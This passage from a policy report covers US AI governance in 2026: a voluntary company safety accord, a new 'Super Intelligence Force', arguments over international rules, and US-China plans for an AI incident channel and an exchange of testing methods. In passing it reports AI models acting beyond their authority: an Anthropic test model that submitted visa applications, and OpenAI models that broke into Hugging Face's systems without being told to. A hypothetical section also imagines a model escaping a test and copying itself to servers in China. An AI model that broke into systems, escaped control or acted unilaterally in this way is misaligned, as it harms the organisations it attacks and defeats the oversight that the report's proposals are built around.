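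The accord is broader than the June order because it covers more than hacking and applies during training. But each company chooses its own auditor and doesn't have to publish the results. The accord also doesn't limit how capable a model may be. Rugaber and colleagues noted that companies were already taking some of the steps in it. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as executives "grading each other's homework".

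Trump called the accord "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. He also said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that no statute gives the force any authority.

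The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The leaders commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, and one of its three subjects is "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The leaders didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. But after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, they warned that they would not tolerate companies delaying their reports.

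| Measure | Who takes part | What companies do | Who checks | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Give officials up to 30 days' access before wider release | The NSA and other agencies | The order has no penalty |
| Accord of 29 September | Six American companies | Run internal controls and hire an external auditor | The auditor and a board committee | The accord has no penalty |
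| Super Intelligence Force's reporting system, still being built | AI companies | Warn the government of incidents | Officials under Michael | The force has no statutory power to punish it |

Searches found no White House reply to Ansari's letter. The closest thing to an answer is Trump's comments to reporters on 29 September about working with China. Although the two governments had just agreed on an incident channel, he said he hadn't wanted to do anything "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

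### Cheating and the American lead

Many opponents of global limits expect China to cheat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that once both governments believe a lead of a few months could be decisive, each has an overwhelming reason to break an agreement. A country that did so, he wrote, could win before the other could respond. This fear has some basis in history. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme.

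That convention had no inspectors, however. Senator Van Hollen and his colleagues pointed instead to nuclear agreements that Washington and Moscow verified. Current tools aren't good enough to verify the most demanding limits on AI, but the argument about cheating is much weaker against modest measures. If China failed to report an incident, the United States would miss a warning that it wouldn't get today either.

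Trump's objection is mostly that rules could reduce the American lead over China. On 29 September he described AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place". On that view, anything that slows American companies helps China. Supporters of a coordinated slowdown reply that both countries would slow down together. The objection is also too broad, because some rules would reduce the lead much more than others. A 30-day review might delay every American release by 30 days, but the delay wouldn't grow with each model, because the developer could work on the next one during the review. If only the United States paused, it could lose a day of its lead for every day of the pause.

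People also disagree about how large the lead is. Trump said the country was "leading by a lot", while the five senators wrote in August that Chinese models were "rapidly narrowing" the gap. Better measurements could settle much of that dispute, but not how much danger a country should accept to stay ahead. Trump gives the greatest weight to winning, while many of those calling for a slowdown think uncontrollable AI would be a disaster whoever built it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, The Straits Times reported.

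### Foreign control and voluntary rules

Kratsios objects that an international body could gain control over American technology, and this worry has some basis. According to headlines in The Straits Times, Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, and developing countries called at the General Assembly for a bigger say in AI's future. Countries without a frontier AI developer could easily vote for limits that would not hurt them.

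Ansari's request partly avoids this problem because she wanted Trump to lead. He could refuse terms he disliked and insist on a nonbinding text. A body without enforcement powers, like the one Altman proposed, could issue standards but not impose them on the United States. But even a weak body creates pressure to comply, and some Americans object to that in principle. Others think a limited loss of independence is worth accepting in exchange for limits on rivals. This disagreement is largely about values, so better evidence about AI would probably do little to resolve it.

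Supporters of voluntary rules argue that laws can't keep up with the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, Duball reported. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. Companies can also act on their own judgement within hours. On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to.

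OpenAI's record also supports the opposite view. OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a New York Times report that Duball cites. Voluntary restraint depends on managers listening to such warnings when a delay would be expensive. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked about the accord, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" But he thought companies couldn't simply ignore such a code, especially as demands for regulation grew.

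Critics in the United States wanted more than a code. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much when hacking incidents would do more harm as models improved. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. He objected that the American people were bearing the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

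The companies' closeness to Trump adds to these doubts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, and he and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation makes independent enforcement more important, though it doesn't show that the accord is a favour. Ferguson's commission might provide some enforcement. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might have a case against a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it. But Trump didn't mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

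A law doesn't have to contain every technical detail, which also weakens the argument about speed. Congress could require testing and let an agency update the tests and thresholds, much as Trump's order leaves the threshold to the NSA. The five senators wanted a statute partly because it would be more predictable than the administration's case-by-case decisions. An international agreement could likewise impose a duty to test and let a technical body revise the methods. It is uncertain whether that body could revise them fast enough, since each revision might need the consent of countries that distrust one another.

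### Risks and models from other countries

The case for international rules starts from the fact that an AI incident in one country can cause harm in another. Mascellino's article links to testing incidents, including one at OpenAI that involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australians had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and most of the governments behind September's call for mandatory testing are in a similar position.

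The administration's main response is to strengthen defences. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities and is meant to get security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. These defences work against any attacker, including one whose government would never sign an agreement, but they do less about the problem that alarmed Congress. The five senators wrote that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's network without being told to, and the main federal hacking law is generally aimed at people who break in on purpose.

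American rules alone also can't stop a foreign developer from releasing a dangerous model, and they might expand its market. The five senators argued that sudden restrictions on American models would lead customers to adopt Chinese ones, which are often cheap and easy to deploy. They reported that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. The company attacked by OpenAI's models had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American ones refused to help with much of the work.

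The senators used these examples to argue for clearer American rules, but the examples also support an agreement with China. If both countries tested their models to the same standard, customers couldn't avoid the tests by switching suppliers. The administration prefers to restrict Chinese developers through export controls on chips. These controls can slow the development of future models without Beijing's consent, but they don't affect models that people around the world have already downloaded. The policy's success depends largely on how quickly China can replace American chips.

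### Who would set the terms

Supporters of American leadership also want Washington to write the rules while it is ahead. The Problem Solvers Caucus wanted the United States to lead on standards, and Van Hollen's group expected other countries to adopt whatever Washington and Beijing agreed on. Other governments are already drafting proposals, and the United States may have less influence over them if it stays away.

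David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, unintentionally gave this side a useful example when he called the accord "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence". No foreign government signed the AI accord, whereas 44 countries agreed on the post-war financial system at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944. The United States had by far the strongest economy of the countries there and got much of what it wanted. It still has enough votes to block the most important decisions of the International Monetary Fund, which the conference created. An American president who negotiated AI rules from a similar position might secure a similar veto.

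Trump accepts that the United States is ahead but draws the opposite conclusion. If the lead grows, waiting makes sense, because he could demand better terms later or do without an agreement. If China is catching up, as the five senators believe, his bargaining position will get worse each month. The comparison with Bretton Woods in 1944 is imperfect, because most countries there needed American money to rebuild, while China has its own frontier developers and would expect to help write any rules it had to follow.

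## What the United States and China have agreed

While Trump was rejecting new guardrails, his officials were talking to China about AI. By early December the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to the American side, Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither government has published detailed terms for these agreements.

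### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first trip to China by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He gave no date or agenda in the remarks carried by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

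American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second round followed. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Beijing agreement revived the lapsed contact. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, described the promise of the new channels as "uncertain". Trump had invited Xi to Washington for the autumn, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), so officials had about four months to produce something.

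### Washington in September

Officials discussed AI at trade talks in the United States the weekend before Xi arrived. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating the incident channel, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

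Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

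The White House and Chinese lists are nearly identical on AI. Both include a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side, showing small differences. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026", wording that would rule out an earlier meeting.

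They also use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and includes no agreement about terms. Both names refer to AI in general.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went a little further than either list. He said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). But Kratsios, Trump's science policy director, wrote on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

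### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added two subjects that were on neither September list: how to test models before release and how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

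Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Afterwards, the two governments described the AI results quite differently.

According to the official Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account presents these as each leader's wishes, and the only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

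Bessent announced something more definite on CNBC the next day: Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first described the pledge as covering "any military decisions", then as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

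The pledge is wider than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments recorded the 2024 pledge in their own accounts of the meeting. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting contains nothing specific about military AI, so for now Bessent is the only source for the new pledge.

Trump gave a third version, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he told the APEC meeting the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

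The two countries kept competing over chips. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the change to test the improvement in relations.

### Whether the dialogue has met

The United States and China may already have met on AI, depending on what counts as a meeting. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the trade talks before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That fits the wording of both September lists, which describe the promised exchange as the "next" one rather than the first.

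It is much less clear whether the dialogue has met since the leaders formally agreed to it. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. As of 17 November, two days before Trump met Xi, the talks had not yet taken place. Searches up to early December found no announcement or report of a November session.

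Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, or they may have missed the date. A short delay wouldn't matter much in itself, but the date was one of the few parts of the September agreement that outsiders could check.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne listed tariff cuts and the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting. Neither government has announced a goal on AI for it.

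### How the incident channel would work

Suppose an American company finds that one of its models has escaped from a test and copied itself to servers in China. The company tells the US government, and an official decides that the event is serious enough to warn China. Somebody in Beijing receives the message, judges whether it is genuine and gets the servers disconnected. US officials then need a reply to know whether the copy is still running.

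The governments have settled very little of this sequence in public.

| Step | What officials have said | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a channel | Both governments agreed to establish one | Settled; no announcement that it is working |
| Event that triggers a warning | "AI incidents" in China's list, "SI incidents" in the American one; Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models | Unspecified: no definition or threshold |
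| Company tells its government | Nothing in either September list | Unspecified between the two countries |
| Sender and receiver | Either country can alert the other | Governments settled; offices unspecified |
| Timing | Bessent wants prompt alerts | Unspecified: no deadline |
| What the sender discloses | Nothing | Unspecified |
| What the receiver does | Nothing | Unspecified |

The trigger matters most because it determines whether anyone sends a message at all. The original American proposal covered only national security threats. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent described in his November speech a channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, the incident was plainly serious, but an official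 could have argued that it didn't threaten national security, let alone China's.

A rule about each country's own models would also be hard to apply to models that anyone can download. Bessent told CNBC that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. If a criminal in a third country downloaded such a model and ran it on his own computers, Beijing might be expected to send the warning but would have no way of knowing about the attack.

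The terms could be much more precise, as they were in a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. A similar agreement on AI could require a warning whenever one country's model gains unauthorised access to computers in the other, and require the developer to shut down every copy it controls.

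As of 17 November, officials had also not said who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz noted that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that link had designated equipment and staff at each end. Bessent negotiated the AI channel, but the Treasury doesn't normally respond to computer break-ins. The Super Intelligence Force might be a more natural sender of alerts because it is building a system for American companies to report incidents.

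Negotiating the channel alongside trade helped because the officials already knew each other and met often. But a dispute over another issue could interrupt it. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military ones because Nancy Pelosi, then the House Speaker, had visited Taiwan. Either side could also refuse to answer when the other calls. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

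A useful warning would probably need to include when the incident began, which systems the model reached, how it got in and whether it was still active. The method of entry is the most useful detail to the defender and the hardest for the sender to disclose. The two governments could agree on a minimum warning that omits the method, then send more detail once engineers have fixed the weakness.

The receiver would also have to believe the message. Chinese officials who were told that an American model was loose on Chinese servers might suspect that the warning was a cover story for an American cyberattack. Regular test messages and prior agreement on what evidence to send would help. The two governments could arrange both through the dialogue, if it meets.

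### The exchange on testing models

The plan to exchange testing methods is at an earlier stage than the incident channel. Bessent said only that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's published accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen meetings don't mention testing, although a dialogue on risks could include it.

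| Step | What officials have said | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to an exchange | Bessent expects one | American expectation; no Chinese confirmation found |
| Models covered | "Advanced models" | Unspecified: no threshold |
| What the countries share | "Best practices" | Methods, according to Bessent; test questions and results unspecified |
| Who takes part | The two governments, through the dialogue | Role of companies and independent evaluators unspecified |
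| Duty to test | Nothing | Unspecified |
| Action after a bad result | Nothing | Unspecified |

The two governments could share their best testing methods in full and still let a company release a model that nobody had examined. The American review is also voluntary, so Bessent could not promise that every American developer would use the methods he was sharing.

Some information would also be much safer for the two sides to share than other information. Evaluators could explain how they notice that a model has recognised a test, or how much time and computing power they need to draw out its full abilities, which would help both countries without revealing much. Sharing the classified American test of hacking skills would be riskier, because a rival could learn from its tasks which attacks American officials fear and which ones they know how to carry out. Test questions about pathogens pose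 a similar problem.

If the exchange worked, it could also fix the weakest part of the incident channel, which is the threshold for warnings. The governments can't easily agree on one while they measure danger in different ways. With a common test of, say, a model's ability to copy itself, they could require a warning when a model that had scored above a certain level escaped its developer's control. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

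### Readings of the September result

Few analysts called the Washington summit a breakthrough, but they disagreed about how much the AI agreement mattered. Some thought the channel might be the most consequential result of the visit, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". He was referring to military and crisis communication as well as AI.

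The agreement can be seen as a useful start because the two presidents get on unusually well now, and their successors may not. Officials who know whom to call could still prevent a misunderstanding if relations later worsen. Both countries also give up very little, since neither has to slow its own developers or let in inspectors.

Agreeing to talk requires little of either country, which also makes others doubtful. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), a discussion among eight specialists, listed the launch of the dialogue among the results but technology competition among the unresolved questions. A country can agree to talk about risks without doing anything to reduce them, and it can cite the talks when critics ask for more.

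The sceptics more accurately described the agreement as it stood in September, when it consisted of a few sentences without definitions. The more hopeful analysts were judging what officials might develop from it, and the evidence on that since then is mixed. Bessent added testing to the agenda, and Trump and Xi kept AI on theirs, but more than two months after the summit nobody had publicly defined an incident, named the people who would handle one or confirmed another session of the dialogue.

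### The results and Ansari's request

No source found in these searches links the letter to any of these results. Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue in May, four months before Ansari's letter circulated, and the American proposal for alerts came out of trade talks that Bessent was already leading. The letter may have added slightly to the pressure on Trump, but so did many other things that month.

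Ansari asked for a global framework, but the measures cover only the United States and China. These two countries matter most for frontier AI, so starting with them could be sensible. But neither government has promised to tell Kenya, for example, if an American or Chinese model breaks into a hospital network there. There are also no shared rules yet of the kind that Van Hollen's group expected other countries to adopt.

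The agreement between Trump and Xi is also narrower in scope than Ansari's framework, which was "to guide the development" of AI. The incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, and the military pledge covers how armed forces use AI. Sharing test methods comes closest to what she described, because better tests could change how a company prepares a model for release. But nothing in the agreement requires developers in either country to do anything differently.

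Ansari left open whether her framework should be binding. What the United States and China agreed in September is almost certainly not binding, so either president could drop it without breaking a law. The two governments issued separate lists rather than a common text. One test American officials use to identify a binding agreement is whether its promises are specific enough to judge if a country has kept them, and these are too vague. The military pledge is weaker still, because the two governments have described it differently.

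Ansari wanted Trump to lead, and his administration did propose the alert system, host the September summit and put testing on the agenda, but it has led only in talks with China. The Miami summit will bring Trump and Xi together with the leaders of most other large economies, so it would be an obvious place to invite more countries into the incident channel. But Stan reported in September that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI.
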